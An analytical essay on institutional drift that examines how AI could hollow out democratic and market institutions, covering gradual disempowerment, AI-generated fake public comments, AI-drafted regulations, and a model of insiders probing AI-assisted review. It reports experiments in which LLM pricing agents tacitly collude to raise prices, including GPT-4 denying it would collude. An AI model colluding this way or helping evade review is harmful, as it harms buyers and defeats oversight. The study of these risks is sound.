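When people say that an institution changed without a decision, they may mean that no one made a decision, that no decision was decisive, or that no decision was visible. These claims need different evidence, and a case can support one while contradicting another.

A single dated refusal, ruling or amendment disproves the claim that nobody made a decision. The claim is clearly false for American labour law, and also false for the federal minimum wage, since Congress has repeatedly rejected increases. It is more plausible for the period between when conditions begin to change and when somebody first proposes an update. Over the whole life of a rule, it is rarely true in the strictest sense, because somebody wrote the rule, but the author of a 1935 law can hardly have decided what it would do in 2026.

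Whether any decision was decisive depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the answer can differ by outcome. Two more votes on 14 or 15 June 1978 would have ended the debate, and the labour bill would probably have become law. The filibuster may therefore have been decisive for the text of the law, but union membership might have fallen almost as far without it.

A decision event can change the probability of an outcome without settling it. An institution's history can therefore include many decision events even if removing any one of them would have made little difference.

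Decisions also differ in how visible they are. Almost nobody noticed the clause on employers' health plans when Congress passed the 1974 pensions law, whereas the filibuster against the labour bill four years later was on national television. Viewers could learn which senators were blocking the bill, but not how workplaces would differ twenty years later if it passed.

Decisions that contemporaries overlook may still turn up in statutes, minutes and voting records. When they do, there was something to object to, but people did not object in time because they did not see it. A historian can go back to the 1974 clause knowing what it led to, while someone assessing risk in 1974 would have had to pick it out of a long pensions law without that knowledge.

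## How AI could change democratic institutions while their rules stand

Most of the effects of AI that worry researchers have not happened yet, so anyone assessing the risk today is in much the same position as a reader of the pensions law in 1974. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account of these effects. It argues that AI could take away people's influence over the state even if every adult kept the right to vote. A version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It is a position paper, and its case rests on history and theory rather than on measurements of what AI has done so far.

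### Why governments need people

Citizens steer a government deliberately through elections and public consultations. Kulveit and colleagues think that the government's dependence on people may be an even more important influence, though a less visible one. A government needs workers to run the economy and the civil service, taxpayers to fund it, and soldiers and police officers to keep it in power. It also needs most of the population to obey the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. A government that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights.

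Kulveit and colleagues draw their main comparison with rentier states, which live largely on outside income such as oil revenue. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The researchers expect a state living on the profits of AI to become less responsive to its citizens too.

AI could reduce a government's need for people in several areas at once. If AI systems did most of the work in the economy, they would generate most of the tax revenue. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer officers who could refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. AI systems might also draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, until people needed their own AI systems to understand the law.

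In the milder of their two scenarios, elections continue, crime falls and public services improve. But politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones, and citizens find it harder to challenge the answers. In the more severe scenario, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as an obstacle. The authors think this could end in human extinction. Nobody has to plan either outcome. Each ministry or company adopts AI because it is cheaper or faster, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

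### Which steps would be drift

The argument combines several kinds of institutional change:

| Projected step | What changes | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers, so wages supply less of the state's revenue | The surrounding conditions | Drift, if votes then have less influence under the same electoral law |
| Governments replace police officers and soldiers with machines that obey every order | The enactment | Deliberate change in enactment |
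| Ministries add AI systems that draft laws or assess cases | A new step beside the old procedure | Layering |
| Officials use AI to apply existing laws to a new purpose | The enactment | Conversion |
| Legislators cut back civil liberties because they no longer need people's cooperation | The formal rules | Displacement |

Only the first step is drift in the strict sense, because the others involve someone buying a system, adopting a procedure or changing a law. For the first step, R in the formula E = f(R, x) is the electoral law, x is how much the state depends on its voters, and E is how much their votes influence what the government does.

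Even the first step would be hard to establish as drift, because no obvious amendment to an electoral law would make a state need its citizens' work again, whereas Congress could update the minimum wage by changing a number. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measures such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors. But they expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because every limit means giving up something valuable, which gives companies and governments a reason to evade it.

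The effect is also hard to measure. Researchers have proposed tracking the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. These are research proposals, so they cannot yet show whether votes have lost influence. Legislation can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Would voters allow it?

Voters who noticed that they were losing influence could elect a government that promised to restore it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so people may lose the means to resist in all three. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.

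This reply explains why resistance would be hard, but a government that needs nobody's taxes still has to win the next election. Retired Americans, for example, do little paid work but have defended Social Security very effectively. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that retired people vote in a state that still needs everyone else, including the police officers and soldiers who would have to enforce the cancellation of an election. Their argument would then depend more on AI replacing police and soldiers than on governments no longer needing people's taxes. A government that relied on AI for revenue but on people for its army would still have strong reasons to respect an election result.

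The comparison with oil states has a similar weakness. It may better explain why some countries never became democratic than how an established democracy would stop being one. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it also still taxes its workers.

Another objection is that earlier technologies eventually made most people better off. *Gradual Disempowerment* responds that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. Much of the disagreement over gradual disempowerment is about whether this technological forecast is right.

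The starting point is also open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues assume that societies now serve human preferences fairly well, though not completely or in every case. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that participation has long favoured organised and wealthy groups. This makes the starting point lower and more uncertain, but it does not refute the mechanism. If a government ignores poorer voters in 2035, a researcher would have to show that it listened to them more in 2020 before calling this a decline.

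*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the argument with a numerical simulation. In the simulation, governments keep attending to visible crises while neglecting slow problems, and delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. People keep the vote but lose the expertise to contest AI decisions. This becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. These numbers depend on equations and settings that Sahoo chose, not on data from any government, so they don't show how long a real country would have.

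### Public comment when writing is cheap

Public comment on regulations is a better place to look for drift that has already begun. American federal agencies must generally publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and explain their final decision. This duty is clear and has stayed the same, but writing a comment now takes almost no effort.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the effort of writing as a filter that kept the number of comments and appeals within what officials could read. If one person can produce thousands of different, plausible submissions, the filter disappears, but officials have no more time to read them. An agency can group 20,000 copies of a form letter and read the text once. If all 20,000 differ and each takes five minutes to read, reading them takes about 1,670 hours, which is most of a working year for one person.

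Officials can learn from comments which arguments people have and roughly how strongly the public feels. Legally, the arguments matter most. Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both previously handled public comments in federal jobs, and they warn that a high total can obscure the few comments with useful information.

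Fake comments are older than generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and it went on to repeal them. The New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A college student submitted about 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

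The best-documented recent case is from Southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people. In June 2025 it considered two rules to phase out gas-burning appliances, and received more than 20,000 comments against them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Public records confirm this number, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by GovTech, and Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. The board rejected the rules seven to five, Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports.

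The district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the comments. CiviClick denies sending any message without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. One platform clearly delivered the comments, and some people disowned theirs, but it is not known how many comments were false or how much of the text AI wrote. Planning Magazine is right to say only that an AI platform "may have helped" to generate them.

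It is also unclear whether the comments changed the result. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece by campaigners, concludes that the flood of comments seemingly worked. This is possible, since two members could have reversed the result by voting differently. But the gas industry had also lobbied against the rules, and the district had weakened them before the vote.

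The campaigners describe two other cases. In the San Francisco Bay Area, an industry group used a platform called Speak4 to submit dozens of comments against clean air rules, and ten residents said they had not sent the messages in their names. In North Carolina, fossil fuel companies used CiviClick in 2025 to support a gas pipeline expansion, and some of the people officials contacted said they knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. As with the net neutrality comments, using real people's names without consent is impersonation. It would be wrong even if writing took a lot of effort, so it is a separate problem from the drift.

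Comment counts can also mislead without AI. Until September 2026, the federal comment website regulations.gov let anyone who attached a file claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and added that number to the public count. As a test, Marcum and Haddad (2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*) raised one proposal's count from 310 to over a million. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

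### How agencies have responded

The agency that runs regulations.gov removed the question on 4 September and relabelled the count six days later. These changes corrected the displayed total but did not help officials find out who had written a comment. California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the South Coast campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

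In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, began a study of how agencies receive and process comments. National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026) notes that the Conference's request for evidence mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically. The study could lead to new, non-binding recommendations. Since the Conference is at least considering an update, it is too early to call this neglect.

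Agencies could use software to filter out generated comments, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that any filter makes errors. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments from real people and 20,000 generated ones. A filter that catches 95% of the generated comments and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones would discard 50 real comments and leave 950 real and 1,000 generated ones, so more than half of the remaining comments would still be generated.

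They expect overloaded agencies to require more complicated forms or introduce paid and priority channels. These barriers would reduce the overload but would also favour people with time, money and lawyers. As in the cases Galvin and Hacker studied, people working around an outdated rule would create new problems. None of the responses above goes that far, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

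Checking identities would not fully restore the old effect. If most people asked AI to write their comments, a long and careful letter would no longer show that the writer knew or cared much about the subject, even if every author were real and every comment honest. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore suggest different ways to consult the public. People could vote on short statements instead of writing their own, or agencies could consult panels of randomly selected citizens. These changes would come closer to an update, but they would still require a reliable way to check that participants are real people.

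The evidence supports only a narrow claim of drift. The number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion, but that was already true in 2017. Marcum and Paine also write that a federal proposal rarely attracts even 100,000 comments. These cases do not show that agencies now make worse decisions because AI has overwhelmed them.

### A tax system that relies on wages

AI's effect on the tax base is still almost entirely a projection. In the 2025 fiscal year the US federal government raised about half of its revenue from individual income tax, a third from payroll taxes and a little under a tenth from corporate income tax. Payroll taxes fall on wages, which are also the largest part of the income subject to individual income tax. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of capital, the same tax code could raise less revenue. But Kulveit and colleagues themselves observe that labour's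 share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

A simple calculation shows how the drift would work. Let w be labour's share of national income, and let t_L and t_K be the average tax rates on income from labour and capital. Revenue as a share of national income is

T = t_L × w + t_K × (1 − w)

Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. If labour receives 60% of national income, tax revenue is 24% of national income. If labour's share falls to 40%, revenue falls to 21%, although nobody has changed the tax rates.

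The government could still collect slightly more money than before if AI also made the economy 20% larger, because 21% of the new national income would exceed 24% of the old. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with who supplies the money. In this example, labour's share of revenue falls from 75% to about 57%. Legislators could bring revenue back to 24% of national income by raising the tax rate on capital to 20%, but this would make the state even less dependent on workers, since labour would then supply only half of the revenue.

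The authors see a similar problem with using the money to support people who have lost their jobs. This would protect their incomes, but they would depend on the state just as the state stopped needing them.

This concern would be weaker if most people owned enough capital to be important taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues are sceptical of that solution, citing Beren Millidge's point that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. This example shows that old capital can lose importance during rapid growth, but it doesn't show that the state would stop needing the owners of new capital.

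The timing could make drift hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over one task after another. Wages rise, then collapse before automation is complete. If that happened, wage tax revenue could grow for years, and legislators would see little reason to revise the tax code until shortly before revenue fell. The projection illustrates a possible path and does not forecast when wages would start to fall in any country.

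### A language model that drafts regulations

A plan by the US Department of Transportation would add the kind of step that layering requires. In early 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the department intended to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's large language model. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) summarises and criticises the plan. Officials apparently believed that AI could do 80 to 90% of the work that legal and policy experts usually do. The general counsel reportedly said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough".

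The department would keep its duties under the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to justify each regulation, and would remain legally responsible for the result. Courts could still strike down a regulation as "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, they check whether the regulation is reasonable and whether the agency has reasonably explained it.

The added step could still change how the old requirements work. Officials who have to write a long justification themselves may discover that their proposal conflicts with a statute or the evidence. If Gemini writes it, the department can meet the formal requirement without anyone having thought the proposal through. Some staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading.

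This also involves some drift. Regulations often take a long time to write, which limits how many an agency can issue or repeal. If drafting took minutes, the same Act would restrain an agency less, just as it restrains commenters less when they can generate letters with AI. Supporters of the plan envisaged people monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions", which suggests that one system might answer comments written by another.

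Ascher notes that administrations of both parties have used AI tools for years. This plan would give the model a larger share of the policy-making. The reports describe an intention and do not show that a regulation drafted this way has taken effect. It is also debatable whether a new working method counts as a new rule. The change would be layering if the department formally instructed its staff to begin with a Gemini draft, but a change in how existing rules are enacted if officials simply began to do so.

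Courts may limit such changes. Former federal officials warn that judges could overturn actions in which agencies used AI (SEJ, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026). This check works only if somebody sues and judges have time to examine the reasoning, which they may not if the number of regulations grows.

### Peterson's model of inherited procedures

A government that builds AI into its procedures leaves those procedures to its successors. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a formal model to examine what happens if a successor wants to weaken democratic checks. In the model, the successor carries out executive aggrandisement by conversion, using procedures that an earlier government set up for good administration. Peterson derives the results from assumptions and does not test them on data.

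The model has three stages:

1. The state puts safeguards in place, such as limits on who can use the system and how often, a separation between those who review decisions and those who carry them out, and quick ways to challenge a decision.
2. Institutions under pressure to save time or money choose how widely to use AI and how far to standardise its use.
3. A new executive inherits the system. It is democratic with probability 1 − δ and autocratic with probability δ.

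Standardisation matters because an AI system usually produces an uncertain assessment, while an office has to approve or question an action. For example, an office might approve anything the system rates at least 80% likely to be lawful, flag anything below 60%, and have a person review the rest. Peterson calls the resulting boundary between approval and flagging the "alignment surface", and the degree of standardisation "codification".

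As a government uses AI for more of its cases, it tends to need more codified rules that leave less to individual judgment, because staff can check a smaller share of the AI-assisted cases. If staff can review a tenth of all cases by hand, they can check half of the AI-assisted cases when AI handles a fifth of the total, but only one in eight when it handles four-fifths.

An autocratic successor can abuse power openly or covertly look for harmful actions that the review process will approve. To find them, officials can draft an action, see whether the system flags it, reword it and try again. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a harmful action that passes review and stays in force long enough to matter, the chance of at least one success would be 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100. In an ordinary office, the same officials would have to persuade many people, any of whom might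 refuse or tell a journalist.

### The exploitability threshold

In Peterson's simplified version, the probability that hidden abuse succeeds is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here x is the share of official decisions that pass through the AI-assisted process, and s is the degree of codification from 0 to 1. The term μ₀ stands for the risk that would exist without the process, and η for how easily insiders can exploit it. Stronger safeguards reduce both. An analyst chooses a level of concern p̄, and the scale at which the risk reaches it is

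x* = (−ln(1 − p̄) − μ₀) / (η × s)

Suppose that μ₀ is 0, η is 1 and the level of concern is 25%. The state then reaches the threshold when 58% of decisions pass through the process if s is 0.5, or 32% if s is 0.9. Safeguards that halved η would double both figures. The first would then exceed 100%, so if s is 0.5, the state would not reach the threshold however much AI was used.

A government could cross the threshold through many small expansions, each with a reasonable administrative justification. But the analyst chose the level of risk that defines the 58% threshold, and crossing it would not cause a sudden breakdown.

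### Why more codification can raise the risk

Codification makes open abuse harder, because records and clear criteria expose obvious violations. It also makes hidden abuse easier, because a stable boundary lets insiders reuse what they learn from each attempt. If F₀ is the probability that open abuse succeeds, the total probability of failure under an autocrat is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × (1 − p)

Peterson uses "failure" to mean that oversight bodies no longer reliably prevent or reverse abuses by the executive, though elections may continue. The table uses invented numbers to show how F can first fall and then rise. Its assumptions are that F₀ = 0.5 × (1 − s)², that 60% of decisions pass through the process, and that μ₀ = 0 and η = 1, as before.

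| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Hidden abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| 1 | 0% | 45% | 45% |

The first steps towards codification help a lot because they stop blatant violations. After about the midpoint, there is little open abuse left to prevent, but further codification keeps making hidden abuse easier. With different numbers, the turning point would move or disappear.

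Reforms often combine better records for courts and auditors with more uniform approval criteria. In Peterson's model, better records always reduce the risk, while more uniform criteria always increase it. The model therefore supports keeping the records but limiting how freely insiders can test proposals against the criteria.

This contrasts with Mahoney and Thelen's expectation that conversion occurs where officials have a lot of discretion. In Peterson's model, lower-level officials lose discretion, which makes conversion easier for the leader. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Peterson still assumes that the law contains contested cases. If codification clarified the law fast enough to remove most of these cases, it could also reduce hidden abuse. Peterson acknowledges this in an appendix, and the main result depends on ambiguity shrinking slowly.

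### Why adoption is hard to reverse

A budget crisis or a backlog may lead a government to expand AI use before it strengthens the safeguards. After the crisis, a later democratic government inherits services that depend on the system and staff who work with it. Peterson assumes that this government keeps the system's scale and records and tries only to make the approval criteria less uniform. It stops when further improvement no longer seems worthwhile, which may leave the risk above the threshold, whereas a government starting afresh in normal times would have chosen a safer system.

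Much of this follows from Peterson's assumptions that a stable boundary helps insiders more and more, and that repairs become difficult before they are complete. Both are plausible, but we cannot tell from the model how large either effect is. The model also doesn't explain why an autocrat who controls the government would search for loopholes in an inherited system rather than replace it. The inherited system is probably useful to the autocrat mainly while courts and voters can still punish an obvious break with the law.

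Peterson makes two predictions that researchers could check. The first is that after a change of government, contested actions will pass review more often in agencies where AI-assisted procedures are widespread and have stable criteria, especially if insiders can test proposals quickly. The second is that agencies that expanded AI use during a crisis will later reverse only part of the expansion. A good test would compare similar agencies under the same new government, some with such procedures already in place and some without.

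## How AI could change market institutions while their rules stand

American competition law still rests largely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that courts once used against unions. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The owners of two petrol stations on the same road break this rule if they agree to charge $4 a gallon, but not if each watches the other's sign and never cuts prices because the other would probably match the cut within the hour. Economists call the second case tacit collusion. US courts do not treat it as illegal in itself, because nobody has agreed to anything and a judge could hardly order a business to ignore its competitor's prices.

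Tacit collusion is hard for people to sustain, but pricing software may make it easier. In the formula E = f(R, x), R is Section 1, x is how firms set prices, and E is how well the law protects buyers from prices above the competitive level. Section 1 would drift if software let more firms keep prices high without an agreement.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard model to work out when sellers will hold back in this way. Let π_c be a seller's profit per period when both keep prices high, π_d its profit in a period when it alone undercuts, and π_n its profit when both compete. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's. If the other seller answers a cut by competing for good, keeping the price high pays when

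π_c / (1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δ × π_n / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_n)

If a seller earns 10 per period when all sellers keep prices high, 14 in the period when it undercuts the others, and 6 per period once they retaliate, high prices can last only if δ, the weight it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.5. Sellers can meet this condition without communicating if they notice each other's price cuts and care enough about later profits. A program that checks competitors' prices every few minutes shortens the period in which undercutting is profitable, which brings δ closer to 1.

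### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden breaks in how a station set its prices. Most of these breaks came around the time the software became widely available. Stations that adopt may also differ from the rest in ways that affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect local conditions at one station.

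Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both adopted. In an early version of the study, from 2020, the average increase was 9%, and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. The comparison with stations that had no competitor is the most informative part of the design, because those stations should have gained too if the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition".

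The study does not show how this happened. The programs may have learned to keep prices high, the supplier may have designed them to, or some owners may have had an understanding that nobody discovered. Tacit collusion is also unusually easy for petrol stations, because they sell much the same product and display their prices. The software was older than today's language models, so the study provides little evidence about them.

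### From trial and error to language models

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that fairly simple programs could learn by themselves to price above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a score for each price in each situation and increasingly picks the price with the best score. Once trained, the programs responded to a price cut by charging low prices too, then gradually returned to the higher level. Critics doubted that businesses would use such programs, because training was slow and expensive and competitors could easily exploit them.

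Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote itself notes for the next period, and set a price. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

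The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first repeated that profit was the goal, and the second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but were substantially higher with the first, which also brought profits close to a monopoly's. Telling the agents to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the second set of instructions.

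In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. Each unit cost the firms 1 to supply, and the results cover the last 50 periods:

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-5.2, average | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Buyers paid about 22% more than under competition, so a more capable model had not removed the problem.

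Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents priced this way. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price. Sentences about undercutting led to a lower price. The notes therefore influenced the prices, though it remains unclear what in the models' training made them write such notes. GPT-4 firmly answered no when asked whether it would collude, so several shopkeepers could use it in good faith and still end up with collusive prices.

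Ordinary attempts to improve performance could make collusion between AI agents worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that optimising the agents' instructions for profit made tacit collusion more stable, and that the collusion persisted in test markets with different demand. A firm could optimise its agents' instructions in the same way without considering whether its prices were competitive.

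### How easily the high prices break down

Real competitors seldom use identical software with identical goals. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
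| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened considerably when the models had different goals or data, but not when they differed in size, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Collusion also failed when a language model faced a Q-learning program. This may help explain why margins at pairs of German stations rose only when both stations had adopted software.

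Five sellers may not be enough to keep a market competitive if most of them are large. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. The four largest, which together held 95% of the market, consistently produced less than the competitive benchmark. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that the number of sellers alone is a poor guide to how competitive a market will be.

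All of these markets are far simpler than real ones, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Keppo and colleagues note that language models have set real prices too recently to produce much public data. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI for some domestic fares, but that does not show that its fares are above the competitive level.

### RealPage and the new state laws

Governments have responded mainly to a different practice, in which competitors use the same supplier's software. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it under the Sherman Act, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data on rents and leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Prosecutors have something closer to an agreement in such a case, because each landlord has a contract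 with the same company and may know that its competitors do too.

The department proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage's software would no longer use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and the company could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the department no penalty. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind the case, though they varied access to past prices in a simulation and did not study rents.

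The parties settled, so no court decided in that case whether the practice was illegal. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software as each other, holding that the licences did not by themselves restrain trade. The guests who sued had not argued on appeal that the hotels pooled confidential data, so the decision does not rule out cases like the one against RealPage.

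An amendment to California's competition law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. It prohibits using or supplying such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing somebody into adopting the price the method recommends. Plaintiffs can also get a case past its first stage more easily, because their complaint no longer has to rule out that the firms acted independently. New York passed a narrower law in October 2025 against software that coordinates residential rents. Colorado's legislature also passed a bill on rent-setting software, but the governor vetoed it in May 2025. Senator Amy Klobuchar and colleagues introduced a federal bill against algorithmic price fixing in 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress.

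### Drift, update or conversion?

How AI changes market institutions while their rules stand depends on whether firms share a supplier or run separate programs. If landlords pool confidential data through one company, the Justice Department can rely on an old reading of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, under which competitors may not coordinate through a go-between. Applying this reading to software keeps the law's purpose, so it is not conversion. The laws in California and New York update those states' own rules. Relative to federal law, they are layering, like state minimum wages.

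Separate programs that raise prices without communicating with each other are a better example of drift. Under California's amendment, two shops that both use GPT-5.2 might share a "pricing method", but a prosecutor would still have to show an agreement or coercion. Courts could close this gap by treating such pricing as an agreement, but that would be a new reading of Section 1, and judges would then have to explain why two human shopkeepers who follow each other's prices have not also agreed.

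The size of this drift is still uncertain. Section 1 did not cover tacit collusion long before anyone used software, so an analyst has to measure how much it has increased. Only the petrol study comes close, and it covers German stations rather than markets governed by the Sherman Act.

Enforcers can still investigate how a firm uses its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This warning matters most when the firm's use of the model involves an agreement with others. Section 1 does not prohibit the prices a firm sets without any agreement, even if the firm fully understands its program.

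### Protection that depends on having an employer

Many protections in the United States depend on being an employee, including the minimum wage, overtime pay, unemployment insurance, the right to form a union and, for most people of working age, health insurance. Independent contractors generally have to do without them or pay for their own. The same rules would therefore protect fewer people if companies moved work from employees to contractors or AI systems.

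There is little sign of such a shift so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 11.9 million people who worked mainly as independent contractors in July 2023, or 7.4% of all workers. The share was 6.9% in 2017 and 7.4% in 2005. The Census Bureau found that about 54% of Americans had health insurance through an employer in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. The contractor survey took place only eight months after ChatGPT's release, so it can rule out an early effect of generative AI but not a later one.

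The causes of the gaps in this protection predate generative AI. Employers' health cover was shrinking, and opponents were blocking updates to labour law, decades earlier. Companies that dispatch drivers through an app already relied on contractors in the 2010s. In California, the dispute over whether such workers were employees led to several formal decisions. The state's supreme court made it harder to classify workers as contractors in 2018, the legislature wrote the court's test into law in 2019, and voters exempted app-based drivers in 2020.

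If AI replaced employees, the usual statistics on employment law coverage might barely change. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and 900 of them are employees, so employment law covers 90%. If companies turn 100 employees into contractors, coverage falls to 80%. If they replace 100 employees with AI and those people find no other work, the law covers 800 of the 900 remaining workers, or 89%. In both cases 100 people lose the law's protection. To capture the loss in the second case, researchers would need to count protected people as a share of all adults, not of workers.

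The remedies also differ. A legislature can bring contractors back under the law by defining "employee" more broadly, but no definition will cover people without work. To protect them, it would have to tie the protection to something else, such as residence, as countries with universal health insurance do. They would then keep their protection, but according to the gradual disempowerment argument they would still lose influence.

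### The case for leaving the law alone

Legislating to close each such gap may be a mistake. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers tend to overreact to new technologies and that general legal principles usually cover them already. For example, a false and damaging statement can be defamatory whether a person or a chatbot produced it, provided somebody was at fault in publishing it. Manufacturers are liable for a defective self-driving car much as they are for other defective products.

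He objects to laws about particular technologies for three reasons. Legislators cannot collect all the scattered, local knowledge they would need to write good rules. Large technology companies have the money and organisation to shape the rules in their favour. Laws are also hard to repeal, so early guesses remain binding after the technology has changed. He prefers broad standards such as "reasonable care", which courts can apply to new facts case by case.

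One of his main examples is itself a case of drift. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, and in 1996 extended it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The text stayed much the same for the next 25 years, but its possible reach grew enormously as computers spread to every office. Because the Act prohibited "exceeding authorized access", an employee who checked private email at work against company policy could arguably be breaking a federal law. In 2021 the Supreme Court adopted a narrower reading in the case of a police officer who had looked up a number plate for private reasons.

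In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) expect the same from AI laws that apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Legislators meant these thresholds to cover only the largest models, but they will cover many more as computing becomes cheaper. The effect is the opposite of what happens to a fixed minimum wage, which buys less as prices rise. If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier recommend a sunset clause, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. They also suggest delaying a law until an agency can enforce it, and requiring a later review of whether it worked.

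A sunset clause prevents an outdated rule from surviving through neglect, but it also lets opponents of a useful rule end it by blocking its renewal, without needing the votes to repeal it.

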